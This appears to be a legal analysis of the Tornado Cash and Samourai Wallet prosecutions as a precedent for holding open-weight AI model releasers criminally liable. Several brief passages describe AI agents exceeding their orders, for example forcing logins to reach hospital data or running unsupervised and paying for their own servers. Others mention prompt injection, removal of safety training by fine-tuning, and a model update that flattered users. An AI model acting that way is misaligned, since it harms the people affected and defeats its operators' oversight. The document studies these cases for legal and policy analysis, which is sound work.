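# Criminal Prosecution of Privacy-Tool Developers as a Precedent for Open-Weight AI Developers

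## Crypto mixers, open-weight models and the crimes in question

In 2025 federal prosecutors in New York won convictions against the makers of two cryptocurrency privacy tools, Tornado Cash and Samourai Wallet, which criminals had used to hide where their money came from. A jury found Roman Storm, a founder of Tornado Cash, guilty on one of three counts, and the two founders of Samourai Wallet pleaded guilty. All three had built software that other people used, both lawfully and unlawfully, and none was accused of stealing the money.

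Companies and researchers who publish open-weight AI models seem to be in a similar position to mixer developers. They let anyone download, run and modify a model's trained parameters, called its weights, and some users will commit crimes with the model. People also run these models as agents, programs that pursue a goal with little supervision, and an agent may do harm that nobody told it to do. Whether prosecutors could prosecute the publisher of a model (the releaser) as they did mixer developers depends on how the two technologies work, what crimes the mixer developers were charged with, and how much one conviction settles for later defendants.

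### How a mixer hides a payment

Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether record payments on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows the sender's address, the recipient's address and the amount of every payment. Addresses are strings of characters that don't include names, but once somebody links an address to a person, anyone can see all the payments that person has made or received through it. A mixer is a service or program that pools many people's coins so that outsiders cannot match deposits to withdrawals.

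Suppose ten people each want to move 1 ETH (one unit of ether, Ethereum's currency) to a new address. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) describes how Tornado Cash does this. Each user's computer generates a random secret and computes its hash, a scrambled value that nobody can use to recover the secret. The user then sends the hash and exactly 1 ETH to the pool, which is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that runs automatically when someone sends it a transaction. After ten deposits, the pool holds 10 ETH and a public list of ten hashes.

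A week later one of the ten, call her Alice, wants her money. She submits a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she knows the secret behind one of the ten hashes without revealing which one. The contract checks the proof, checks that nobody has already used the same secret to withdraw, and pays 1 ETH to the new address she names. An observer sees ten identical deposits and a withdrawal that could belong to any of them, so they have a one-in-ten chance of guessing the depositor. *Tutela* (2022), which presents a tool for measuring privacy on Ethereum, calls the group of possible depositors the "anonymity set" and shows how one user's carelessness reduces the others' privacy. If Bob, another of the ten, withdraws to an address that observers already connect with his deposit, they can rule him out, which leaves nine possible depositors for Alice's withdrawal. The real pools are much larger.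 Cristodaro and colleagues counted 66,211 deposits into the 1 ETH pool on Ethereum up to June 2025.

The deposits must be equal, because an unusual amount makes a deposit traceable. *zkMixer* (2025) gives the example of a lone deposit of 0.123 ETH, which anyone could match to a withdrawal of the same sum. Ethereum also charges a fee for each transaction, which Alice cannot pay from her empty new address. If she funds that address from her old wallet, she recreates the link she wanted to erase. She can instead give her proof to a relayer, a third party who submits the withdrawal, pays the fee and keeps, say, 0.02 ETH, leaving her 0.98 ETH.

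Tornado Cash is non-custodial, meaning that its makers never hold or control the users' money. The operator of a custodial mixer takes users' coins and sends other coins back, and could steal them, freeze them or refuse a customer. In Tornado Cash, only the person who holds the secret for a deposit can withdraw it. For a time the developers could still change the pools' code, but in 2020 they gave up that power in a public procedure with more than 1,100 participants, as Judge Don Willett (2024) recounts in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. After that, nobody could alter or remove the pools. The developers later built a separate contract, which can be altered, that keeps a register of relayers and collects a fee from them for holders of a Tornado Cash token. The criminal cases are partly about how much such surrounding infrastructure should count against a developer.

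People use mixers for different reasons. One of the plaintiffs in *Van Loon* wanted to donate to Ukraine without Russian hackers tracing the gift to him. North Korea's Lazarus Group needed to launder close to a billion dollars in cryptocurrency that it had stolen. According to Willett, nearly a quarter of the funds sent to mixers in 2022 had ties to money laundering. That share is too large for developers to dismiss laundering as rare, although crime did not account for most of the traffic.

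### What it means to publish a model's weights

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers set by training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and lets customers send requests to the model. The developer of an open-weight model uploads the file to a public site such as Hugging Face, and other people then run copies on their own machines.

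The developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, restrict or cut off their access, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, and another party can remove the safety training or build the model into an autonomous agent without the developer's knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. It could stop offering the file, but anyone who had stored a copy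 could keep using it or post it elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore treats release as irreversible.

Removing a model's safeguards takes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Casper and colleagues report that users have published thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned for this purpose. Few criminals have the hardware and expertise to fine-tune the largest models, but one capable group can do it once and share the result.

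Developers of both kinds of software lose control of it after release, but mixer developers can see more of how theirs is used. Every deposit into Tornado Cash appears on a public ledger, so its developers, like anyone else, could watch the proceeds of a well-publicised theft arrive. Developers who release model weights have download counts and news reports. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that they cannot monitor deployments of a released model, detect patterns of abuse, or trace a particular misuse to its source. This difference is substantial where guilt depends on what the developer knew.

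### Who is behind the harm

An agent built on a published model could break into a hospital's computer network while run by an operator who is a stranger to the model's releaser. How the law can treat the break-in depends on the operator's part in it.

The simplest possibility is misuse, where the operator told the agent to break in. The operator is then an ordinary human criminal who used an AI model as a tool, and whoever released the model is in roughly the same position as the mixer developers, having made a tool that someone else used to commit a crime.

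An operator may also ask for something lawful, such as a survey of waiting times at local hospitals, and the agent may get past a login page to find the figures. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines this kind of case, mostly under English law. An agent may exceed its orders because its training left it with the wrong aims, because it made an error, or because an outsider planted instructions in text that it read (a "prompt injection"). If an outsider planted instructions, the case becomes one of misuse by that outsider. In the other cases Krook sees a "responsibility gap", Andreas Matthias's 2004 term for harm done by a machine whose behaviour its manufacturer could not foresee. The AI has no legal personality and no guilty mind, and neither the user nor the developer predicted what it would do. The gap is narrower than this suggests, because an operator who has seen an agent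 force three logins and leaves it running can hardly claim that a fourth was unforeseeable.

The last possibility is an agent with no operator. Its owner may have died, lost control of it or forgotten it while it kept paying for server space from a cryptocurrency wallet. There may then be no one whose instructions a court could examine, and attention would naturally turn to whoever started the agent and to the model's releaser. The term "rogue AI agent" covers an agent with no operator and one that exceeds its orders, but not one that carries out a criminal's instructions.

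### Section 1960

The offence behind both sets of mixer convictions was conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. The underlying statute is 18 U.S.C. 1960, or Section 1960, which the US Code's *Prohibition of unlicensed money transmitting businesses* (2022) gives in full. Anyone who knowingly conducts, controls, manages, supervises, directs or owns such a business faces up to five years in prison. Subsection (b)(1) then defines "unlicensed" in three alternative ways:

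- Branch (A) covers a business that operates without a state licence where state law makes that a crime. It is no defence that the owner did not know a licence was necessary.
- Branch (B) covers a business that has not registered with the federal government, which in practice means with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau.
- Branch (C) covers a business that moves funds "known to the defendant to have been derived from a criminal offense" or "intended to be used to promote or support unlawful activity".

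Branches (A) and (B) punish missing paperwork. Despite the statute's title, a business with every required licence could still violate branch (C). The second half of (C) does not specify whether the customer's or the defendant's intention counts. All three branches apply only to a "money transmitting" business, which the US Code defines to include "transferring funds on behalf of the public by any and all means". The definition does not mention custody, so both sides can argue over whether it covers software that moves money its developers never hold.

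Model weights do not transmit anyone's funds, so Section 1960 would seldom apply to someone who releases them. A prosecutor would need a different underlying crime, most plausibly one under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute. The reasoning used in the mixer cases to get from a tool's criminal use to its maker's guilt could still carry over.

### Agreement, assistance and states of mind

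The two main doctrines are conspiracy and aiding and abetting. Conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime, made with the intent to bring it about. The crime need not succeed, though the general federal conspiracy statute requires at least one of them to take some step towards it. Aiding and abetting means helping another person's crime with intent that it succeed, and the law punishes the helper like the person who committed it. Somebody must have committed the crime, even if the police never catch them. The help can be slight. Krook cites an English murder case, *R v Gianetto* (1997), in which the court thought that a husband who answered "oh goody" to a plan to kill his wife would have given enough encouragement. Neither doctrine fits an AI agent well, because the law treats it as software, which cannot be a party to an agreement or the guilty person whom somebody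 else helped.

Criminal law also grades the defendant's state of mind. Suppose a developer releases a model that turns out to be good at breaking into networks. If the developer never tested for this, and any careful developer would have, the developer was negligent, which means failing to notice a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. If tests revealed the danger and the developer published the model anyway, the developer was reckless, which means consciously disregarding a serious risk. The next level is knowledge, where the developer is aware, or practically certain, that a particular gang is using the model against hospitals, and keeps supplying the gang with new versions. The highest level is specific intent, the purpose of bringing about or assisting the crime, where the developer publishes the new version so that the gang can break into the hospitals' networks.

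Most of the argument over tool-makers is about the gap between the top two grades. Branch (C) requires knowledge that the money is dirty. Conspiracy and aiding and abetting also require an intent to take part. A developer who learns that thieves use the service and keeps it running plainly has the knowledge, and a jury may or may not infer the intent from it.

### What "precedent" can mean

In the strict legal sense, a precedent is a ruling that later courts must follow. In the federal system, Supreme Court decisions bind all lower courts, and a court of appeals' decisions bind the trial courts in its region. *Van Loon* is such a ruling, and it favoured Tornado Cash. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the Treasury could not impose sanctions on the unalterable pools because code that nobody can own is not "property". But the ruling interpreted a sanctions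 statute and, according to the law firm commentary Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit limits OFAC's ability to sanction crypto transactions*, left the Justice Department's power to prosecute largely untouched.

A trial judge's written opinion has less force because it binds no other judge, even one in the same courthouse, although a well-reasoned opinion on a new question often persuades other judges. Jury verdicts and guilty pleas have even less force, because they decide one defendant's case and give no legal reasoning that another court could adopt. In Storm's case, the jury also deadlocked on the two more serious counts. The law firm Foley wrote that the trial left open whether developers of privacy tools are criminally liable for what others do with them, and that the verdict gave the industry "no clear guidance".

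In a looser sense, a precedent is a signal that shows prosecutors what they can attempt and developers what they should fear, and it does not require a ruling. According to Foley, market participants generally assumed before the 2023 indictment of Storm that non-custodial services had no duty to register with FinCEN, and the indictment alone cast doubt on that assumption. Usage figures suggest how strong official signals can be. Cristodaro and colleagues found that within a month of the Treasury's sanctions in August 2022, Tornado Cash transactions had fallen by more than 90 percent on all three blockchains they studied, although the pools still worked as before. Dutch authorities announced the arrest of a Tornado Cash developer in the same week as the sanctions, so the figures do not show how much of the drop was due to each. When the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, few users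 returned.

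## The Tornado Cash trial and what it has left undecided

Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev launched Tornado Cash in 2019. When Storm asked the court to dismiss his case in 2024, prosecutors answered that the service included a website, a user interface and a "network of 'relayers'" as well as the pools of coins, CoinDesk (2024) reported. Storm's lawyers said he could not control the software or keep thieves from using it, and argued that writing code is different from running a money laundering business. Most of the later disputes in *United States v. Storm* depend on whether the parts of Tornado Cash made up one business and whether Storm ran it.

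### What the founders built

In 2020 the founders gave up their power to change the pool contracts, and a "decentralized autonomous organization", or DAO, then took over decisions about the service, as Crowell & Moring's *Tornado Cash Charges Set Stage for Clash Over Control* recounts from the indictment. Holders of its token, TORN, voted on proposals. They could not change the pools, but they could change other parts of the service, such as the register of relayers. According to the indictment, the three founders kept 30 percent of the tokens, which carried votes and a share of the fees.

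Ordinary users reached the pools through the website, which prepared each deposit and sent it to the user's wallet (the program that holds their keys and signs payments) for approval. People with enough technical skill could skip the website and use the contracts directly. The founders kept the site online, improved it and paid for its servers.

They also stood to profit if more people used the mixer, because heavier use made TORN more valuable. The indictment cited messages in which Semenov wrote that they needed to pump the token's price, according to CoinDesk (2023).

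### The indictment of August 2023

Federal agents arrested Storm in Washington state on 23 August 2023, the day a Manhattan court unsealed the indictment. The indictment charged Storm and Semenov with three conspiracies. According to the IRS's *Tornado Cash founders charged with money laundering and sanctions violations* (2023), conspiracy to commit money laundering and conspiracy to violate US sanctions each carry up to 20 years in prison. Conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, the Section 1960 charge, carries up to five.

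Semenov, a Russian national, was still at large, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on him the same day. Dutch authorities had arrested Pertsev a year earlier on related charges (U.S. Treasury Department, 2023). A Dutch court later sentenced him to five years in prison, and he is appealing. Storm was therefore the only founder to face an American jury.

Prosecutors alleged that criminals had laundered more than $1 billion through the service and that the founders knew about it. Much of the evidence that they knew came from the victims. After thefts from two cryptocurrency exchanges, apparently KuCoin in 2020 and BitMart in 2021, the exchanges' representatives wrote to the developers, who declined to "offer any assistance". The founders also did not check customers' identities or run an anti-laundering programme, both of which the government said the law required.

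The sanctions count concerned April and May 2022, when the Lazarus Group used the mixer to launder hundreds of millions of dollars from a single theft. The founders added a filter to block addresses on the sanctions list and announced that they now complied with sanctions. Prosecutors alleged that the founders had agreed in private chats that the filter would not work. A thief could evade such a filter by first moving the coins to a new address, or by skipping the website and using the contracts directly.

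Other allegations suggested that the founders were hiding their role. Storm wrote to Semenov that they "should never ... talk as if we own tornado". Hours after the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash itself in August 2022, Storm allegedly began moving $7.8 million out of an account on the Binance exchange. The message about ownership is ambiguous, because it could come from someone who secretly controls a business or from someone who has given up control and worries that careless wording will suggest otherwise.

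### Judge Failla refuses to dismiss the case

In March 2024, Storm moved to dismiss the indictment. His lawyers argued that Tornado Cash never took custody of anyone's money, that the law had given him no fair notice that his work might be criminal, and that the First Amendment protected his work because code is speech. Judge Katherine Polk Failla of the Southern District of New York rejected these arguments in a telephone hearing on 26 September 2024, as CoinDesk's *Tornado Cash Dev Roman Storm's Criminal Case Will Proceed to Trial* (2024) reported.

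On custody, Failla read Section 1960 literally and declined to add a control requirement. "A control requirement is not in the statute", she said before the trial, as quoted in L33tz's article *Roman Storm Should Not Be Acquitted, Government Says* for The Rage, an outlet sympathetic to Storm. On free speech, she accepted that code can be expressive but took the view that the government can regulate what it does when it runs.

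A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the indictment's factual claims are true. Failla had therefore decided that a person who did everything the indictment described could be guilty, and left a jury to decide whether Storm had done those things.

Before the trial, the government dropped the allegation under branch (B), that Tornado Cash had failed to register with FinCEN, and kept branch (C), on moving money known to come from crime. Failla told prosecutors that they were "walking a really fine line" and spoke of "the craziness of what the charge looks like", since they were now accusing Storm of running an unlicensed business without claiming that it had needed a licence.

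The change also deprived the defence of some of its best material. FinCEN guidance from 2019 appears to exempt non-custodial software from the registration rules, and senior FinCEN staff had told the same prosecutors' office that a mixer which never holds its users' private keys is probably not a money services business. They were discussing Samourai Wallet, but their reasoning applies at least as well to Tornado Cash. Once registration was out of the case, Failla barred Storm from mentioning FinCEN to the jury. Her decision follows from branch (C), which does not depend on registration, but it meant that jurors judged whether Tornado Cash was a money transmitter without hearing what the responsible agency had said about such software.

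### The trial

The trial lasted four weeks in the summer of 2025. Prosecutors tried to show that Storm knew whose money he was helping to move, that he profited, and that he could have changed the service but chose not to.

A New York lawyer for the exchange BitMart had emailed Storm to ask for help recovering stolen funds, and Storm had replied that he could not help because he did not control the pools. The emails proved that he knew of the theft. Prosecutors also called his answer a lie, on the ground that he controlled "the Tornado Cash protocol as a whole". Storm was right that he could not return the money, since he did not have the depositor's secret. But he did have power over the website, and the government argued that he could therefore have made future thefts harder to launder, for example by requiring users to register.

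Internal messages showed that Storm and his colleagues worried about criminal liability. The government argued that the sanctions filter was just for show and told jurors that when the defence spoke of privacy, it meant "hiding money for criminals".

Storm's lawyers answered that he had built a lawful tool for people who wanted to keep their finances private, that he had never intended criminals to use it, and that he had no operational control over the transactions. They later said that criminal funds made up no more than 15 percent of the money that passed through the mixer in the period covered by the charges. This is compatible with the government's claim that the service laundered $1 billion. If that was 15 percent of the total, then about $6.7 billion went through the mixer, and $5.7 billion of it was not criminal.

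### The verdict

On 6 August 2025, the jury found Storm guilty of conspiring to violate Section 1960 but could not agree on the other counts. Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting* (2025) matches each result to its number on the verdict form.

| Count | Conspiracy charged | Maximum sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Money laundering | 20 years | No verdict |
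| Two | Unlicensed money transmitting (Section 1960) | 5 years | Guilty |
| Three | Sanctions violations | 20 years | No verdict |

The government presented the outcome as a clear win. The U.S. Department of Justice quoted the U.S. Attorney, Jay Clayton, as saying that Storm and Tornado Cash had helped North Korean hackers and others to "move and hide more than $1 billion of dirty money". DeFi Education Fund's *Rule 29 and Rule 33 Motions*, from an advocacy group that backs Storm, describes the deadlock as a sign that the government's whole theory was weak. Neither reading is reliable, because federal verdicts must be unanimous and a single juror holding out for acquittal or conviction can cause a deadlock. The jury may have agreed that Storm knew criminals were using the service but disagreed over whether he had joined in their laundering. Jurors don't give reasons, so the verdict doesn't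 settle this.

Some advice to the industry overlooks the theory behind the conviction. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) concludes that people who develop or operate mixers should ask a lawyer whether they are money transmitters and how to get a licence. This advice would help against branches (A) and (B), but on the government's reading of branch (C), a licence would not have protected Storm from conviction.

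Failla let Storm stay free on bail. She said that the "stability of the verdict is very much in play" and that Section 1960 raised perhaps the most interesting legal issues of the case, so he had every reason to stay and fight.

### The motion for acquittal

Storm then asked Failla to set aside the guilty verdict and to acquit him on the two open counts. Criminal Rule 29 allows a judge to do this when the evidence was legally insufficient, but the judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the government and let a conviction stand if "any rational trier of fact" could have found every element of the crime proved. The phrase comes from the Supreme Court's *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), which the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2022) quotes in an unrelated case. Storm can therefore win by showing either that the government proved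 too little or that what it proved is not a crime.

Storm filed his motion for acquittal in the autumn of 2025, and the government opposed it in November. The government argued that four weeks of evidence had been enough, according to CoinDesk's *Judge Should Not Acquit Tornado Cash Dev Roman Storm, Prosecutors Argue* (2025).

The parties disputed whether Tornado Cash transferred anything. Storm argued that the website only "reads" the blockchain and never "writes" to it. When a user makes a deposit, the user's own wallet sends the money. The government called this "both factually wrong and irrelevant" and pointed to withdrawals, which it said were "performed exclusively by Tornado Cash, not the user's wallet". At the later hearing, the prosecutor, Ben Arad, compared the service to someone who, for a fee, emails a third person instructions to wire money to a particular account. Arad argued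 that the person sending the email transfers money, even though someone else presses the button.

The government has a stronger argument about withdrawals than about deposits, because the recipient's wallet sends nothing when a relayer submits the transaction. But relayers were outsiders, and the argument works only if they belonged to the same enterprise as Storm. Arad called them part of the "cohort operating Tornado Cash". Court documents described in The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) show that Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm that helped the government build its case, ran a relayer in 2022. It did so to earn fees. If every relayer was part of the business that Storm is guilty of conspiring to operate, the government would have to explain why its own contractor was not part of it.

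Storm argued again that a money transmitter must have custody of the money, and the government asked Judge Failla to keep to her earlier ruling. The defence's task has since become harder. On 7 April 2026 the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind Failla, upheld the conviction of Mustafa Goklu, who had met an undercover agent in his car to exchange bitcoin for cash at an 8 percent commission. Goklu said he had transmitted nothing, since the agent got his own money back in another form. The court held in *United States v. Goklu* (Park, 2026) that moving value to "another location" is enough, even if it never reaches another person. By this reasoning, a mixer transfers coins even when a user is only moving them from an old address to a new one.

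The decision does not settle the custody question, because Goklu took the agent's bitcoin into his own wallet before he handed over any cash and so had custody by any definition. Park also relied partly on FinCEN's regulations, which refer to the "acceptance" of funds from one person and their transmission elsewhere. Storm can argue that he never accepted any funds. The government can respond that Park, elsewhere in the opinion, treated the regulatory definition as one way to satisfy Section 1960 and declined to read it into the statute.

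The defence argued that branch (C), which bans moving dirty money, applies only to businesses that are already federally registered. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, an advocacy group, asked how a business could be "unlicensed" if no agency licenses what it does. The government replied that the defence's reading would produce absurd results, because a business that moved stolen money would be guilty under branch (C) if it had registered but not if it had never registered.

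The government's argument is stronger. The statute joins its three branches with "or", and branch (C) begins with "otherwise", which suggests another way to break the law. Van Valkenburgh's question shows that the statute's title fits its contents badly, but courts give the text of an offence more weight than its title.

Storm argued that the prosecution punished speech because the government had tried him for the kind of software he chose to write. Prosecutors had told the jury that Tornado Cash's decentralised design showed that he meant it for criminals, and had faulted him for not building a different service. The government answered that it had prosecuted him for what the code did, and cited *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 Second Circuit decision on software for copying DVDs. Coin Center contends that later rulings have superseded *Corley*.

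Storm also suggested gentler ways to fight laundering, such as requiring users to keep their own records and show them to exchanges. The government replied that if such alternatives could defeat a prosecution, it could never enforce these laws against large-scale launderers. The government's position is strongest on Storm's running of the website and weakest where it treats the decision to write unalterable code as evidence of guilt. Prosecutors may still use a design to prove a developer's intent even if they cannot punish the developer for publishing it.

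### The hearing of April 2026

Failla heard argument on 9 April 2026. The First Amendment hardly came up. Much of the day went on what exactly Storm had done that was criminal, and the fullest account is by L33tz, in *Acquittal For Storm?*

Storm's lawyer, Brian Klein, began with the government's concessions that mixers are legal and that nobody had shown the founders designed this one for criminals. He said the government's real complaint was that the founders had failed to stop criminals once they knew about them, and "that's just really a negligence case". Judge Failla disagreed. She said prosecutors had made it very clear that they relied on what Storm did, not on what he failed to do, but added that she might still find those acts insufficient.

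The distinction matters because criminal law rarely punishes a person for failing to prevent someone else's crime unless that person had a specific duty to do so. The government therefore needed to point to acts, and Failla pressed Arad to say which ones. Arad agreed that creating Tornado Cash was not a crime. On whether leaving it running was a crime, he said that shutting it down was "one way" Storm could have avoided committing one, and that Storm could also have withdrawn from the operation. Failla asked, "At what point, factually, did criminal liability inhere?" Arad answered that every step Storm took to further the service was a criminal act.

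To support this, Arad argued that a mixer hides stolen money better when it also holds a lot of clean money, so even work done for honest users helped the launderers. DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* reports that Failla replied, "You were doing better before you started talking." She compared Storm's upgrades to Microsoft's upgrades to Windows, which also benefit criminals, and said an improvement that benefits good and bad users equally could not be what matters.

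Arad was right that honest deposits make a thief's coins harder to trace, but his legal conclusion would remove any limit on liability. Every repair to the website would become a crime as soon as the developer learned that one user was a thief, and the honest users would be helping the thief too. One prosecutor seemed to imply that people whose coins had mixed with criminal coins might be liable, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. Patrick Wilson, general counsel of the Solana Policy Institute, called the government's approach "alarming" because it would turn lawful work into crime once criminal use reached some unspecified scale.

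Klein pressed the same weakness. He said "nobody knows" when Storm should have walked away, and asked what share of criminal traffic would be large enough to prove intent. He added that Storm had earned no fees from the relayer network, and pointed out that the pools and the website are still running, although Storm no longer maintains them. Resigning would have ended Storm's own part in the laundering without stopping any of it. This does not excuse him if his part was criminal, since a person who helps commit a crime is guilty even if it could have happened without him, but it does make it harder to say what the law required him to do.

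The government could avoid most of these problems by relying only on acts that made sense as help or cover for criminals, such as announcing a sanctions filter that the founders privately expected to fail. A jury could infer intent from those acts without treating every software update as a crime. Arad stressed the hundreds of millions of dollars that came from the Lazarus Group, and Failla said that she "might even agree" with him on that point.

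Failla warned everyone not to read too much into her questions. Later that month Storm's lawyers sent her a new Supreme Court ruling in favour of Cox, an internet provider whose customers had pirated music. On 25 August 2026 she moved the retrial on Counts One and Three from a proposed date in October to 26 April 2027. No ruling on the motion had appeared by early December 2026.

### The dispute over New York

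Storm lived and worked in Washington state. The Constitution entitles a defendant to a trial where the crime took place. For a conspiracy, this can be any district where a member committed an overt act, meaning a step to further the plan. At the April hearing, both sides spent much of their time on whether any overt act had occurred in Manhattan or elsewhere in the Southern District.

Prosecutors offered several links to New York. Storm paid Infura, a company that provided services for the website and had a Manhattan bank account. He exchanged messages with an investor who was in New York at the time, and with BitMart's lawyer, who was based there. A hacker who had used the mixer was also in New York. The defence disputed each link. It argued that Storm paid Infura in cryptocurrency and that nothing showed the money reached the Manhattan account. It also argued that the messages to the investor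 had nothing to do with laundering, and that the hacker had not used Tornado Cash for anything illegal.

Klein also argued that the payments to Infura could not count because users did not need the website to reach the pools. Failla doubted this, asking "Did it have to be essential?" and predicting that the government would accuse him of "slicing the Salami too thinly". An overt act can be small and legal in itself, such as renting a car for a robbery. The BitMart emails look like the government's best link, provided that Storm's reply was a lie told to protect the scheme. An honest statement that he could not retrieve the money would not have furthered the scheme.

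Two appellate decisions in 2026 dealt with related questions. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran an earlier mixer called Bitcoin Fog. Agents had arrested Sterlingov, a citizen of Russia and Sweden, at Los Angeles airport, and prosecutors tried him in Washington, D.C. The court found that the government had sufficiently tied his conduct to Washington and that its blockchain tracing was reliable (Law360, *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*). Sterlingov is serving a 150-month sentence (U.S. Department of Justice, *Operator of 'Bitcoin Fog' Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison*).

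The decision helps the government on venue, because an appeals court accepted a trial in a city where the operator of an online mixer did not live. It does not bind Failla, whose court belongs to a different circuit, and each venue dispute depends on its own facts. It also does not help with the larger questions about Tornado Cash, because Bitcoin Fog was custodial, as The Rage notes, meaning that Sterlingov took in his customers' coins. The government said Bitcoin Fog processed $336 million in bitcoin, of which $78 million was connected with darknet markets.

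The Supreme Court, by contrast, ruled unanimously in June that the government must try a person for falsifying a document in the district where the falsification took place, not where the investigation it was meant to mislead was based. Epstein Becker Green's *Venue in White Collar Case Tied to Proscribed Conduct* describes this as a rule that venue depends on where the forbidden conduct occurred, not on where its effects were intended. Storm could use this reasoning to argue that a victim or a bank account in New York is not enough to establish venue there. However, the ruling concerned a different statute, and conspiracy law still allows venue wherever an overt act took place.

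### What a ruling would settle

Failla could grant the motion in full or in part, and her reasons would matter more to other developers than the result. If she acquitted Storm because the government had tried him in the wrong district, her ruling would not settle any question about software. Prosecutors could also try to start again in Washington state, because the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. United States* (2023) that a conviction overturned for improper venue does not prevent a new trial in a proper venue.

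If Failla acquitted Storm because his acts did not show enough intent, the ruling would be more significant. She would have to explain what a developer must do, beyond maintaining a tool he knows criminals use, before a jury may convict him. Other trial judges would not have to follow her, but defendants would cite the opinion at once because few judges have considered the question after a full trial.

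The government could appeal an acquittal on Count Two, because winning would restore the jury's verdict. On Counts One and Three, an acquittal for lack of evidence would be final, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977) that the government cannot appeal when a judge acquits a defendant after a jury has deadlocked. An appeal could therefore revive only the least serious charge, although The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid* describes prosecutors' choice as one between appealing and abandoning the case. Prosecutors would also have to make that choice under an April 2025 Justice Department memo that discourages such cases.

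If Failla denies the motion, Storm faces sentencing on Count Two and the retrial on the others. On the evidence, she would be holding only that a rational jury could have convicted, even if another rational jury could have acquitted. Her views on custody and on branch (C) would be legal rulings and more useful to later prosecutors, but they would still be the views of one trial judge.

Only an appeal could produce binding law, and it would take time. Storm normally cannot appeal until Failla has sentenced him, and Goklu's appeal, which began in 2024, took until April 2026. A Second Circuit decision would bind the federal trial courts of New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Appeals judges interpret statutes without deferring to the trial judge, so they could settle whether a person can transmit money that he never holds and whether branch (C) applies to a business that needed no licence. Both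 questions are about payments, so the answers would mean little to someone who publishes model weights.

The question of which acts turn a developer's knowledge into participation matters more for other kinds of software, but an appeal is less likely to answer it clearly. The court could uphold the conviction by finding that a jury could infer an unlawful agreement from the whole record taken together (the BitMart emails, the sanctions filter, the tokens and the private messages). Later developers would then know that this combination was enough, but not whether a smaller part of it would have been.

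## The Samourai Wallet guilty pleas

On 30 July 2025, as lawyers in Roman Storm's trial gave their closing arguments, two other mixer developers, Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill, pleaded guilty before a different judge of the same Manhattan court. They had founded Samourai Wallet, a phone app for storing and sending bitcoin. Like Storm, they never held their users' money, but they ran the server that arranged each mix and had recommended the service to criminals.

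### What the founders ran

The app kept a user's private keys, the passwords that authorise payments, on the user's own phone. Its mixing feature, Whirlpool, grouped users so that their payments went out together, rather than pooling their funds as Tornado Cash did. The Justice Department's *Sealed Superseding Indictment* gives the example of a user mixing 1 bitcoin in units of 0.05. The app first splits the coin among 19 new addresses, each holding one unit, takes out the fees and returns the change. For each unit, Samourai's coordinator server then randomly picks four others from those waiting, and the owners' phones send a joint transaction with five equal payments in and five equal payments out. An observer has a one-in-five chance of matching an output to its source. The server keeps remixing the units, free of charge, until the owner withdraws them, and the number of possible sources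 grows each time.

A second feature, Ricochet, added extra payments ("hops") between sender and recipient, so that an exchange tracing the coins would see several new addresses first. Samourai's server broadcast these payments to the bitcoin network. The website advertised Ricochet as a way to "stump the blacklists", the lists of suspect addresses that exchanges use to block payments, and to guard against unjust account closures. Prosecutors treated this as an appeal to criminals. L33tz points out in *US Government Seeks Maximum Sentence For Keonne Rodriguez And William Hill* that exchanges also close the accounts of law-abiding people who use privacy tools.

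Rodriguez and Hill had no more control over users' money than Tornado Cash's founders did, and perhaps less. A coin in Whirlpool went straight from one address its owner controlled to another. But they had much more control over the service, because Whirlpool could not run without a coordinator. The Tornado Cash pools kept running after sanctions and arrests, but Samourai's service closed in April 2024 when American and Icelandic authorities seized its servers. Anonymous developers soon ran copies of it. Storm could argue that resigning would not have stopped the pools, whereas Rodriguez and Hill could have shut down their service at any time.

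They may also have been able to trace some of the mixed transactions. Prosecutors said the seized servers held enough information to do this for Samourai's mobile users. Hill replied that the app needed the data to calculate balances and that only about 20 percent of users were affected.

### The charges and the founders' own words

Prosecutors charged both men with conspiracy to commit money laundering, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five, according to the IRS's *Founders and CEO of cryptocurrency mixing service arrested and charged with money laundering* (2024). Storm also faced both charges. For the second count, under Section 1960, prosecutors alleged both that Samourai had failed to register with FinCEN and that it had moved money the founders knew to be criminal.

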